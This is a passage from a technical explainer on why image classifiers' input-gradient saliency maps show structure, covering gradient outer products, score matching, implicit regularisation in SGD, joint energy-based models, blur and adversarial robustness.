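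A second theorem by Melamed and colleagues shows that a single direction outside the subspace can change the label of every image in it. The theorem requires many more directions outside the subspace than hidden units. For the hypothetical CIFAR-10 images, it would cover only networks with at most eight hidden units, so it has little relevance to realistic networks.

### The average gradient outer product

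Leftover weights could explain some of the noise. For the structured part of the map, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a direct link between input-gradients and first-layer weights. The work later appeared in *Science*, in 2024. It uses the *average gradient outer product*:

G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

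Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the squared derivative for one pixel, averaged over the training set, so the diagonal drawn as an image is an average squared gradient map. Their *neural feature ansatz* is the conjecture that training makes WᵀW proportional to G. Later versions allow a power of G, such as its square root. The diagonal of WᵀW is the total squared weight on each pixel, so the conjecture implies that the average map is bright where the first layer has large weights.

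The evidence from dense networks is good. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between WᵀW and G was at least 0.97. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets, and the median correlation was above 0.85.

The average map can also show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its map was bright at the eyes, although a person would look at the mouth. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave every test face the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the bright region around the eyes, it fell by 27.22 points.

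Part of the correlation is automatic. Since ∇f(x) = Wᵀv(x), the average gradient outer product is

G = Wᵀ M W

where M is the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ. Whatever the first layer ignores is therefore missing from G as well. If M is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, G is close to a multiple of WᵀW whether or not the network has learned anything. One of the theorems by Radhakrishnan and colleagues describes such a case. With Gaussian inputs and very wide later layers whose weights are random, the proportionality holds on average for any first layer, including an untrained one. The relation can explain how structure passes from the weights to the gradients, but not how it entered the weights.

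In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues also reduced the influence of the random starting weights by starting the first layer near zero and subtracting the starting weights before computing WᵀW. This is reasonable for studying what networks learn, but it removes much of the noise that may appear in the maps of a network with standard starting weights.

Later work has narrowed the conjecture by showing that no single exponent is right for every depth. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove that in networks with L linear layers and no ReLUs, WᵀW equals G to the power 1/L throughout training, given suitable starting weights and very small training steps. With other starting weights, weight decay brings WᵀW and G to the power 1/L together over time.

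They also give a ReLU network that violates the conjecture for every positive exponent. It fits its target, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), perfectly with two hidden units, and the inputs fall equally often in each of the four quadrants. WᵀW is the identity matrix, but G is ¼[[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Its off-diagonal entries are nonzero because both units are active for a quarter of the inputs. No positive power of G is a multiple of the identity.

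Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a more extreme failure. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, the target has nonzero derivatives only with respect to x₁ and x₂, so these dominate G. But the term x₃x₄ has a much larger coefficient, and the network needs larger weights on x₃ and x₄ to compute it for the rare inputs where it matters. After training, the cosine similarity between G and WᵀW was below 0.068 (1 means proportional). Their formula, which follows from the condition for convergence, reached 0.994.

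The formula was also generally more accurate than G for dense networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only at the end of training. For most of the run, it had little correlation with WᵀW. The conjecture about G therefore seems to be a good approximation for many dense networks, not an exact law. Because G is an average over images, even an exact relation would not determine the map for a single image.

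### Adam and convolutional networks

The argument that weights change only by sums of training images holds for SGD, with or without momentum, but not for Adam. Suppose that pixel 2 is always half as bright as pixel 1, so that every training image is a multiple of (2, 1). SGD then changes the weights only by multiples of (2, 1), so the response to (1, −2), a direction absent from every training image, does not change. Adam rescales the gradient for each weight separately, so its first step changes both weights by the same amount, which alters the response to (1, −2).

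Melamed and colleagues' theorem therefore does not cover Adam. In directions absent from the training data, Adam can replace the starting weights with values that are not a sum of training images either. The condition at convergence depends less on the optimiser. It applies whenever the weight penalty is part of the loss, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues used Adam in the experiment that gave 0.994. AdamW, a common variant, shrinks the weights in a separate step, so it has a different condition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that their conjecture also holds in experiments with Adam, though they have not proved this.

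Convolutional networks differ more because they apply the same filters across the whole image. If the right half of every training image is black, a dense network trained with SGD keeps its random initial weights for that half, but a convolutional network applies the filters it learned on the left there too. Training changes these filters by sums of small patches from the training images, rather than sums of whole images. A filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours has 147 weights, and the patches in a large collection of photographs probably vary at least a little in all 147 directions.

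Few starting weights should then remain unchanged, but some may shrink slowly. In linear regression, gradient descent removes the starting weight along a direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. Fine checkerboards are rare in photographs, so the starting weights for these patterns could last a long time. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks and curved data manifolds as open problems.

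*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the conjecture of Radhakrishnan and colleagues by computing the gradient outer product over the patches that a filter is applied to. It reports high correlations between this product and the covariances of the filters in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks trained on ImageNet. But averaging over patches discards their positions, so the relation can help explain why gradients contain edge-like detail, but not why the detail in a particular map falls on a bird in the image.

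## Training a classifier's implicit density model to be better or worse

A small model can classify perfectly without modelling the density of its data, but a large network might model it anyway. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradient maps are structured because the network's implicit density for each class, p_θ(x|y), is close to the true density p(x|y), where θ is the network's weights. If so, the maps should become more structured as the two densities get closer and noisier as they move apart. They tested this by adding terms to the training loss.

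Part of the prediction is true by definition, because the logit-gradient is the score of the implicit density. A network that matches the true score better therefore has logit-gradients closer to it. Only an experiment could show whether such gradients also look more structured and rank pixels better.

### Score matching

Fitting a density directly requires the constant Z, an integral over all possible images. Score matching, which Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, avoids Z by comparing the gradients of the log-densities:

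J(θ) = E ½‖∇ log p_θ(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖²

E is the average over real images. The true score ∇ log p(x) is unknown, so nobody can compute this formula as it stands. Expanding the square gives three terms. Half the squared length of the true score doesn't depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. Half the squared length of the model's score is easy to compute. That leaves the product of the two scores. Since p ∇ log p = ∇p, integration by parts moves the derivative from the unknown density to the model:

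−∫ ∇ log p_θ(x) · ∇p(x) dx = ∫ p(x) trace(∇² log p_θ(x)) dx

This step assumes that p times the model's score vanishes far from the data. The *Hessian trace* on the right is the sum of the second derivatives of log p_θ, one for each pixel value. The objective becomes

J(θ) = E[trace(∇² log p_θ(x)) + ½‖∇ log p_θ(x)‖²] + constant

The true density now appears only in the average over real images, which a training set can approximate. For a classifier, the logit f_i replaces log p_θ(x|i).

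A one-pixel image shows what the two terms do. Suppose the pixel's brightness has mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/a. The model's score is −ax, so the trace is −a and the gradient term averages 2a². Their sum, 2a² − a, is smallest at a = 0.25, which gives the correct variance of 4. Minimizing only the gradient term would give a = 0, a flat density, while minimizing only the trace would send a towards infinity and shrink the density to a spike at 0.

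### Estimating the trace with one extra forward pass

For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, H, is a sum of 3,072 terms, too many to compute at every training step. A standard shortcut is to estimate the trace with random vectors. If z is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of zᵀHz is the trace. But each random vector requires two backward passes through the network.

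Srinivas and Fleuret replaced these with a comparison between an image and a noisy copy. For small noise of size σ,

f_i(x + σz) − f_i(x) ≈ σ z·∇f_i(x) + ½σ² zᵀHz

The first term on the right averages to zero over the noise, so

h(x) = (2/σ²) E_z[f_i(x + σz) − f_i(x)]

is approximately the trace. Training already computes f_i(x), so one noisy copy costs only one extra forward pass. However, a single copy doesn't average out the term z·∇f_i, which adds 4‖∇f_i‖²/σ² to the variance of the estimate. Making σ small increases this variance, while making it large spoils the approximation.

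The method also has trouble with finite training sets. A network can lower the trace without limit by putting an ever narrower spike of density on each training image, and training then collapses. Recent theory restricts the candidates to avoid such behaviour: *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* (2025) proves its error bound for functions whose higher derivatives are bounded. Srinivas and Fleuret tried adding noise to the inputs, an established remedy, but it did not help. They penalised the square of h instead, which gives the full loss for an image with label i:

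cross-entropy + λ [h(x) + ½‖∇f_i(x)‖² + μ h(x)²]

In the main experiment, λ was 10⁻³ and μ was 10⁻⁴.

To make the density model worse, they used *anti-score-matching*, which raises h until it reaches 1,000. A positive trace means that noise tends to increase the density, so the training images sit in dips rather than on peaks. A third network's only regulariser was a penalty on ‖∇f_i‖² (*gradient-norm regularisation*).

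### Four networks on CIFAR-100

All four networks were 18-layer ResNets, a common convolutional design. Srinivas and Fleuret trained them using SGD with momentum on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere. The baseline is therefore slightly smoother than most ordinary classifiers.

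They also generated images from each network by gradient ascent on a logit, starting from random inputs. The GAN-test measures how often a separately trained classifier recognises the intended class in these images.

| Training | Test accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, cross-entropy only | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
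| With gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps changed as the hypothesis predicts. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks produced maps that looked more like the objects than the baseline's did, and the anti-score-matched network produced the noisiest maps. Anti-score-matching lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, so a network can classify nearly as well with much worse maps.

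Srinivas and Fleuret measured the densities more directly by computing exp(f_i(x + σz) − f_i(x)), the implicit density of a noisy image divided by that of the original, and averaging it over the dataset. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks were robust to more noise than the baseline, while the density of the anti-score-matched network rose at lower noise levels. This is somewhat circular as a check on score matching, because h is the average of the same logit difference multiplied by 2/σ².

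The baseline result is more informative about ordinary classifiers, and it counts against the hypothesis. The baseline gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. If its density were the true one, the average of p(x + σz)/p(x) over real images could not exceed 1, because that average is an integral of p(x + σz), which is at most 1. An ordinary classifier's implicit density is therefore wrong even about whether noise makes a photograph less typical.

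The average may exaggerate the problem, because a few very large ratios can dominate it. If heavy noise pushed every image towards one of the 100 classes, the images of that class alone could lift the average above 1 while the ratio fell for most other images. The implicit density could also be inaccurate for noise but roughly accurate for changes that turn one plausible photograph into another. That would still be compatible with maps that contain both a bird and speckle, but it is a much weaker hypothesis than that the implicit density is close to the true one.

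### Explaining one network with another's gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret compared the maps numerically with the pixel-perturbation test, which replaces the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measures accuracy. When each network's own gradients were used to rank the pixels, the score-matched and gradient-norm networks kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched network kept the least.

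A smoother network may simply cope better with altered images, which could also explain this result. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore repeated the test, using each of the four networks' gradients to select which pixels to replace but classifying all the resulting images with the baseline. The networks ranked in a similar order. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-norm networks identified pixels unimportant to the baseline better than the baseline's own gradients did. Both tests gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

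The second version rules out differences in robustness between the classifiers. But it is odd that another network's gradients explain the baseline better than the baseline's own gradients do. Perhaps both networks rely on roughly the same parts of the photograph, and the baseline's gradients add noise to the ranking. If so, the test measures how clearly a map shows where the evidence is, and any method that removes the noise should improve the result, whether or not it improves a density model.

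The shape of the selected regions may also matter. A smooth map tends to remove connected patches of background, while a speckled map removes scattered pixels, including some inside the object. A control with blurred baseline gradients would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference in shape, without changing any network's density. It would take little compute.

### Density or smoothness

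Gradient-norm regularisation produced the best samples in the main comparison, although it contains no term that rewards an accurate density. Its penalty is smallest for a flat density, as in the one-pixel example. Srinivas and Fleuret found the result surprising and concluded that such networks model the density implicitly, but did not explain why. A simpler explanation is that smoothness improves both the samples and the maps, and that score matching helps because it also makes the network smoother.

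The stabilising penalty makes this more likely. Let T be the average squared length of the true score. For the true density, the trace averages −T, so the bracket multiplied by λ in the loss averages at least −T/2 + μT². For a flat density the bracket is 0, which is lower whenever T is above 5,000 if μ = 10⁻⁴.

For real photographs, T is probably far above that. It is at least the sum of 1/variance over all directions in image space. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, so the other 2,856 share 5%. If each pixel value has a variance of 1, T is at least 53,000. For images like these, a flat density scores much better on the stabilised objective than the correct one does. The noise in h adds to this effect because, with one noisy copy per image, the squared term contains a further gradient penalty of 4μ‖∇f_i‖²/σ², which exceeds the explicit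 penalty when σ is below about 0.03.

Anti-score-matching has the opposite side effect of forcing the logit to curve upwards around the training images, so the gradient changes faster between neighbouring images. This curvature alone could make the maps noisier. The experiment confirms the prediction that worsening the density model makes the maps noisier, but it doesn't show whether the worse density model or the added curvature causes the noise.

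The advantage of gradient-norm regularisation on the GAN-test is uncertain. Srinivas and Fleuret also trained score-matched networks with twenty combinations of λ and μ. The best, with λ = 10⁻⁵ and μ = 10⁻³, had 75.37% accuracy and scored 85.64% on the GAN-test, higher than the gradient-norm network. But changing λ to 10⁻⁶ lowered the GAN-test score to 66.11%, and seven of the twenty combinations did worse than the baseline. Two of those seven had clearly failed to train, with accuracies of 9% and 34%. It is also unfair to compare the best of twenty score-matched networks with a single gradient-norm network. The scores vary too erratically to rank the two methods or to show that score matching reliably improves samples.

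Smoothness could help without any density model. The difference between two logits estimates log(p(x|i)/p(x|j)), up to a constant, and its gradient estimates the difference between the two true scores. *DiffRatio* (2025), which uses a classifier to help train image generators, points out that the first estimate can become correct with more data while its gradient stays wrong, because even a small error can have a large gradient if it varies quickly across inputs. If the gradients also satisfy a smoothness condition, they converge to the correct score difference. Penalising the gradient might therefore improve a classifier's estimate of how the class scores differ, without making it model which images are typical.

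The experiment shows that the added terms can produce structured maps, whatever the mechanism, but it doesn't show what produces them in ordinary training. These terms act directly on the logits, so they can shape the function that all the logits share. An ordinary network trained with SGD and enough weight decay has no such free function, so it can't fit a density separately from the class probabilities.

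### A hidden penalty in gradient descent

Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that they have not explained why an ordinary network's density would match the data. They conjecture that SGD contains an implicit gradient-norm penalty similar to the one Barrett and Dherin derived in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). The conjecture is attractive because an explicit penalty of this kind improved the maps in their own experiment.

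Barrett and Dherin compared gradient descent, which moves in steps, with a smooth path that follows the slope of the loss continuously. For a loss L and learning rate η, they showed that the steps stay closer to the smooth path of a modified loss:

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇_θ L(θ)‖²

Suppose a single weight θ starts at 1, with loss ½θ² and a learning rate of 0.1. One step of gradient descent moves it to 0.9. In the same time, the smooth path for the original loss would reach 0.9048, and the path for the modified loss would reach 0.9003. Gradient descent therefore behaves almost as though the loss included a small penalty on steep slopes. This theory assumes that every step uses the whole training set, but *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the analysis to SGD.

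The penalty concerns derivatives with respect to the *weights*, while a gradient map shows derivatives with respect to the *pixels*. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) argued that the one restrains the other. A dense first layer with weights W shows how. If the output's derivatives with respect to Wx have length r, its gradient with respect to W has length r‖x‖, and its input-gradient has length at most r‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Therefore

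‖∇_x f‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖

A small weight-gradient implies a small input-gradient, as long as the weights don't grow too much. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) combines bounds of this kind from all the layers and lists conditions under which the penalty on the loss becomes a penalty on the logits' gradients. One condition is that the gradients of different training examples don't cancel each other too much. This penalty also weakens as training succeeds, because each logit's contribution is multiplied by the square of its remaining error.

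Their experiments support the predicted direction. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the average squared size of the logits' input-gradients over the training images. Larger learning rates and smaller batches made these gradients smaller, even though every network reached zero training loss. Results were similar with momentum and with Adam. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) reached a similar prediction with a different argument: if SGD can settle at a solution without its own steps pushing it away, the input-gradients at the training data must be limited, and the limit is tighter for larger learning rates and smaller batches.

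Later work suggests that the original formula matters less for realistic training. On a loss of ½kθ², each gradient descent step multiplies θ by 1 − ηk, so the steps overshoot by growing amounts once k exceeds 2/η. Deep networks spend much of their training near the corresponding limit, called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) found that Barrett and Dherin's penalty improves the match to gradient descent while training is stable, but that the modified path differs greatly from the real one at the edge of stability. The paper's alternative, the central flow, follows the loss while keeping the curvature below 2/η, and it stayed close to the real path. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derived the central flow as a limiting case of gradient descent.

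The penalty does exist where the theory applies. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimated its strength from the training steps of small networks on MNIST and compared it with Barrett and Dherin's coefficient. They describe this as a calibration check for their method, not as proof that the penalty explains test accuracy. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) adds that the learning rate is only one source of gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions. The smooth path has its own bias, and the two interact, so studying either alone is insufficient.

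Halving every logit halves the input-gradients but leaves the displayed gradient map the same, because the display rescales the brightness. A penalty on gradient size can therefore only add structure if it shrinks the speckle more than the rest of the map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) is more relevant to the question. It argues that larger SGD learning rates reduce the curvature of the network with respect to its inputs, which would make maps more stable between neighbouring images. The argument covers the late stage of training with SGD and doesn't apply to adaptive optimisers such as Adam. A direct test of the conjecture would train ordinary classifiers at several learning rates, match their accuracy, and compare the structure of their maps after rescaling.

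### Which way the gradient points at a noisy image

Another prediction of the density hypothesis can be tested without retraining the classifier. Adding noise σz to a real image x gives x̃ = x + σz. The noise nearly always makes the image less typical, so the true score at x̃ should point back towards x.

This follows from the formula for the score of a density blurred by noise, s(x̃) = (D(x̃, σ) − x̃)/σ². A perfect denoiser D returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced x̃. Averaging over images and noise therefore gives

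E[(x − x̃)·s(x̃)] = E[(D(x̃, σ) − x̃)·s(x̃)] = σ² E‖s(x̃)‖²

The right-hand side is positive. To test a classifier, one would replace s with the logit-gradient of the correct class and check whether the average on the left is still positive.

The test should distinguish a good density model from a poor one. If the images varied along only 216 of 3,072 directions, and the noise were small compared with that variation, the true score would have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the direction back to the clean image. A random direction would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero.

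High accuracy doesn't guarantee a positive result. The best classifier for the two-pixel images with shared noise has the same logit-gradient everywhere, so the average result is exactly zero. Its log-probability gradient points back on average, because noise tends to lower the log-probability of the correct class, but the shared part of its logit-gradient points away by the same amount. It would therefore be best to report the two parts separately for a trained network, since only a shared part that points back would suggest that the network has learned which images are typical.

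The density ratios of Srinivas and Fleuret hint that an ordinary network's gradients point away from the clean image, on average, at some noise levels. The average logit changes with the noise level σ at the rate E[z·∇f_i(x + σz)]. So if the average logit is higher at some noise level than on clean images, the gradients must point away from the clean image, on average, at some lower level. The baseline's average density ratio rose above 1, which suggests that its average logit rose too. But an average of exponentials can rise while the average logit falls, so confirming this would require the logits themselves.

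## One architecture trained at eleven mixtures of classification and density modelling

Score matching changed a classifier's density model and its smoothness at the same time, and Srinivas and Fleuret compared only a few networks. *Joint energy-based models*, which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2019, allow a more gradual comparison. Each is a network with ordinary class logits that learns both to classify images and to model their density, and the experimenter can choose how to weight the two tasks. Chang Ortega and colleagues later trained one architecture at eleven mixtures of the two tasks and compared the resulting maps with human judgements.

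### How the density term works

Training a joint model means raising both terms of the split log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first needs only ordinary cross-entropy, but the second is harder. Write F(x) for log Σ_j exp f_j(x), the function whose gradient is the shared part. Then log p(x) = F(x) − log Z. (The models get their name from physics, where −F(x) would be an energy and probable states have low energy.) Z itself is still out of reach, but the derivative of log Z with respect to the weights θ is an average over images drawn from the model's own density:

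∇_θ log p(x) = ∇_θ F(x) − E_{x′~p_θ}[∇_θ F(x′)]

Training therefore raises F at real images and lowers it at images drawn from the model.

In the one-pixel example, the true variance is 4, the model's variance is 1/a, and F(x) = −½ax². The average derivative of log p(x) with respect to a is −½·4 + ½·(1/a). At a = 1 this is −1.5, so training lowers a and widens the density. The derivative reaches zero at the correct value, a = 0.25, which score matching also gives.

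For photographs, drawing images from the model requires *Langevin sampling*. It starts from some image, often static, and repeats the step

x ← x + s ∇_x F(x) + σz

where s is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. With small steps and σ² = 2s, a long enough run produces samples from the model's density. Grathwohl and colleagues took only 20 steps per update, with s = 1 and σ = 0.01. The matching noise level for that step size would be about 1.4, so their sampler is close to plain gradient ascent on F. They accept the resulting bias because it speeds up training. They also kept a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples and started 95% of the runs from it instead of from static. Training that contrasts real images with briefly sampled ones in this way is called *contrastive divergence*.

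The sampler moves along the shared part of the logit-gradient, so this training constrains F, the function that cross-entropy does not constrain. If the shared part always pointed towards a teapot, the sampler would produce images of teapots, and the next update would lower F at those images.

### The original model and its replication

An ordinary network of the same type, with batch normalisation, reached 95.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three percentage points more than the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues. The joint model's samples had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 38.4, while those of SNGAN, a dedicated image generator of the time, had an FID of 25.5. FID compares the statistics of a pretrained network's features for real and generated images, and lower is better.

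Another of their experiments bears more directly on gradients. They started from static and changed the image until the network gave "car" a probability above 0.9. An ordinary classifier reached that confidence on unstructured noise, while the joint model's images contained recognisable parts of cars. Raising p(car|x) means following the class part of the gradient, which is separate from the density part. Density training must therefore have changed the class part too, through the weights that both parts depend on. The evidence is a handful of pictures, but it suggests that density modelling does more than improve a function irrelevant to classification.

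The density itself is less impressive. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, repeated the original training and matched its accuracy, but got a worse FID of 44.46. He also checked whether the network gave CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen. At its best, one run gave the CIFAR-10 picture the higher density in 57% of random pairs and the other in 61%, where guessing gives 50%. At many earlier checkpoints, the house numbers had the higher average density. All four of his runs, including two with a modified sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132.

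Grathwohl and colleagues had reported 67% for the same comparison. They reached 83% when they ranked images by the length of ∇ log p(x), on the theory that the density is flatter around familiar images. So in their model, the shared part of the gradient carried more information about what is typical than the density did.

Later joint models generate better images. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) divides them into models that keep the sampling loop but run it with less computation or more stably, and models that replace it with a trained generator. Knopov cites an FID of about 9 for a joint model that uses an adversarial search instead of Langevin sampling. But *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) says joint models still generate worse images than dedicated generators.

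### Varying the mixture

Chang Ortega and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of the average log p(y|x), written L_D, and the average log p(x), written L_G:

α (‖∇_θ L_D‖ / ‖∇_θ L_G‖) L_G + (1 − α) L_D

At α = 0 the network is trained only to classify, and at α = 1 only to model density. The other nine networks use α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with the same architecture and data.

The two gradients can differ in length by orders of magnitude, so without the fraction in the formula, one task could dominate even at α = 0.5. Multiplying by the fraction gives the density gradient the same length as the classification gradient before α is applied. At α = 0.3, the weighted density gradient is therefore three-sevenths as long as the weighted classification gradient throughout training. Because the fraction changes at every step, setting α = 0.5 is not the same as maximising log p(x, y), and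 the mixtures don't correspond to a fixed objective.

Sampling full ImageNet photographs at every training step would take too much compute, so Chang Ortega and colleagues trained the joint ImageNet models on the latent codes of a frozen, pretrained *autoencoder*. Its encoder network compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder network turns the code back into an image. A network trained only to classify reached essentially the same accuracy on codes as on pixels, so the compression kept most of the information needed for classification.

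An intermediate mixture did best on each of six tests comparing the networks with people. The best α ranged from 0.3 for the ClickMe maps to 0.8 for matching the spread of human answers on ambiguous pictures. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the network at α = 1 is trained without labels. Its classification layer stays random, so it can't do well on tests that use its class predictions. For example, on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the tendency to classify by shape rose steadily with α, but the result at α = 1 was not meaningful.

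### Agreement with human clicks

The ClickMe comparison directly measures how well the maps agree with the parts of the object that people clicked. At α = 0, the maps were diffuse and fragmented. At 0.3 they concentrated on the clicked parts, and at higher values they lost this focus. Chang Ortega and colleagues plot the agreement scores for two training runs per mixture but don't state their values, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Two runs are also too few to locate the peak very precisely.

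The rise from 0 to 0.3 supports the idea that some density modelling improves gradient maps, as Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis predicts. The fall after 0.3 contradicts the simplest version of that hypothesis, in which a better density model always gives a better map.

A weaker version is still possible, because agreement with clicks is only one kind of structure. People clicked on what identifies the object, whereas the score marks any change that would make the picture more typical, including changes to the grass behind a dog. As α rises, the map could therefore come to resemble the score more and the clicks less. Chang Ortega and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call post hoc, that people look for features that separate categories. Comparing the eleven maps with scores from a diffusion model would show whether resemblance to the score keeps rising after agreement with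 people has peaked.

The way the maps were made also complicates the result. According to the appendix, they show the gradient of the log-density that the network assigns to the latent code, not of a class logit. The difference is small on confidently classified images, where the part shared by all classes makes up nearly all of the predicted class's logit-gradient. But at α = 0 nothing in the loss constrains this shared function, and these networks were trained with Adam, which can change it. The poor maps at α = 0 may partly reflect that freedom. Maps of the log-probability gradient at each α would separate this effect from a change in the evidence the classifier uses.

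The step from latent code to pixels has a larger effect. The input-gradient of the whole system would run backwards through the encoder. Chang Ortega and colleagues didn't want the encoder's gradients to dominate the map, so they used the decoder instead:

map = J ∇_z log p(z)

Here z is the latent code, and each column of J is the change in the picture when one number in the code increases slightly. Suppose an encoder reads only the left pixel of a two-pixel picture, and its decoder sets both pixels to that value. If the derivative with respect to the code is 1, the input-gradient is (1, 0), but the decoder map is (1, 1).

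The decoder map is always a sum of changes that the decoder can produce. Since the decoder learned to produce photographs, even a random latent gradient would give a map with some resemblance to image content. In effect, the method pushes every map towards the data manifold. All eleven networks share the autoencoder, so the autoencoder alone can't explain why 0.3 beats 0 or 0.9, but it could explain much of the structure their maps have in common. The experiment also provides little evidence about pixel-level speckle.

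### Blur as a rival explanation

A simple image filter can also make a classifier behave more like people. Imagen, a text-to-image generator, reportedly makes unusually human-like mistakes when used as a classifier. It first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shrinking alone would make CLIP, a discriminative model that matches pictures with captions, behave more like people.

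They measured *error consistency* and *shape bias*. Error consistency is 0 when a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when their mistakes are always on the same pictures. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

| Model | Error consistency with people | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 |
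| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 |

Blurring needed no retraining and lowered CLIP's accuracy on distorted pictures by six percentage points. It shows that a model can get human-like scores on these tests without a generative objective. Wolff and colleagues didn't run Imagen without the shrinking step, so it is still unknown how much of Imagen's score comes from generative training.

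Chang Ortega and colleagues cite this result as a reason to vary only the objective. Their eleven networks receive the same codes, so a difference in input resolution can't produce the peak at 0.3. But density training might still lead a network to ignore fine detail, and blur would then be how it helps.

Wolff and colleagues tested classifications, not gradient maps, but the effect of blur on a map follows from the chain rule. If B is the blur and f the logit, then

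∇_x f(Bx) = Bᵀ (∇f)(Bx)

For a Gaussian blur, Bᵀ equals B away from the image borders. Blurring the input therefore also blurs the gradient map, which removes speckle whether or not the network models any density. Crediting density modelling with the whole improvement at α = 0.3 would first require applying the same blur to the maps at α = 0. A fixed blur would not readily explain why agreement falls again at higher α.

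### Energies under attack

Grathwohl and colleagues noted that joint training also resembles adversarial training. Both use the input-gradient to find images that strongly affect an output, then change the weights to reduce that effect. Density modelling might therefore improve the maps by making the network more robust.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the energy of each clean CIFAR-10 image with its energy after an adversarial attack. The energy of a labelled image is minus the logit of its label. In the table, TRADES is a form of adversarial training that limits how far an attack can shift the class probabilities, and SADA-JEM is a later, more stable joint model.

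| Training | Mean energy difference | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| Original joint model | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |

These differences set a lower bound on the size of the gradients. If the attack can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, a common limit, a drop of 10.18 in the logit means that the absolute derivatives along the attack's path must add up to at least 324 on average. The corresponding figure is 189 for the original joint model and 47 for adversarial training. Some of the difference may come from the overall scale of the logits, which affects the energies but not the look of a map. The networks rank in the same order by accuracy, which doesn't depend on that scale.

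Joint training thus made the networks less sensitive to attacks that were not part of the training. The ClickMe result can't separate the effect of this lower sensitivity from that of a better density model, because raising α from 0 to 0.3 probably produces both.

Jiang and colleagues also found that generated and real images had similar energies in joint models. In adversarially trained networks, clean and attacked images had similar energies, but the energies of generated images overlapped less with those of real ones. Their method, which adds attacked images to joint training, reduced the mean difference under attack to 0.89 and still generated recognisable images.

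They didn't compare gradient maps, but their networks would suit a test of what makes the maps structured. If it depends on how well a network fits the density, SADA-JEM should have more structured maps than the adversarially trained network. If it depends on low sensitivity, the adversarially trained network should have the more structured maps.

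## Generating images by following a classifier's gradient

Langevin sampling works in a joint model because training keeps correcting the function that the sampler climbs. One can run a similar loop on a classifier that nobody trained to generate images. *Activation maximisation* starts from static or a plain grey image, keeps the network's weights fixed, and repeats the step

x ← x + s ∇f_i(x)

for one class i, where s is the step size. Some versions follow the log-probability gradient instead. A single gradient map shows which small changes would raise the output, and after many steps the accumulated changes form a picture.

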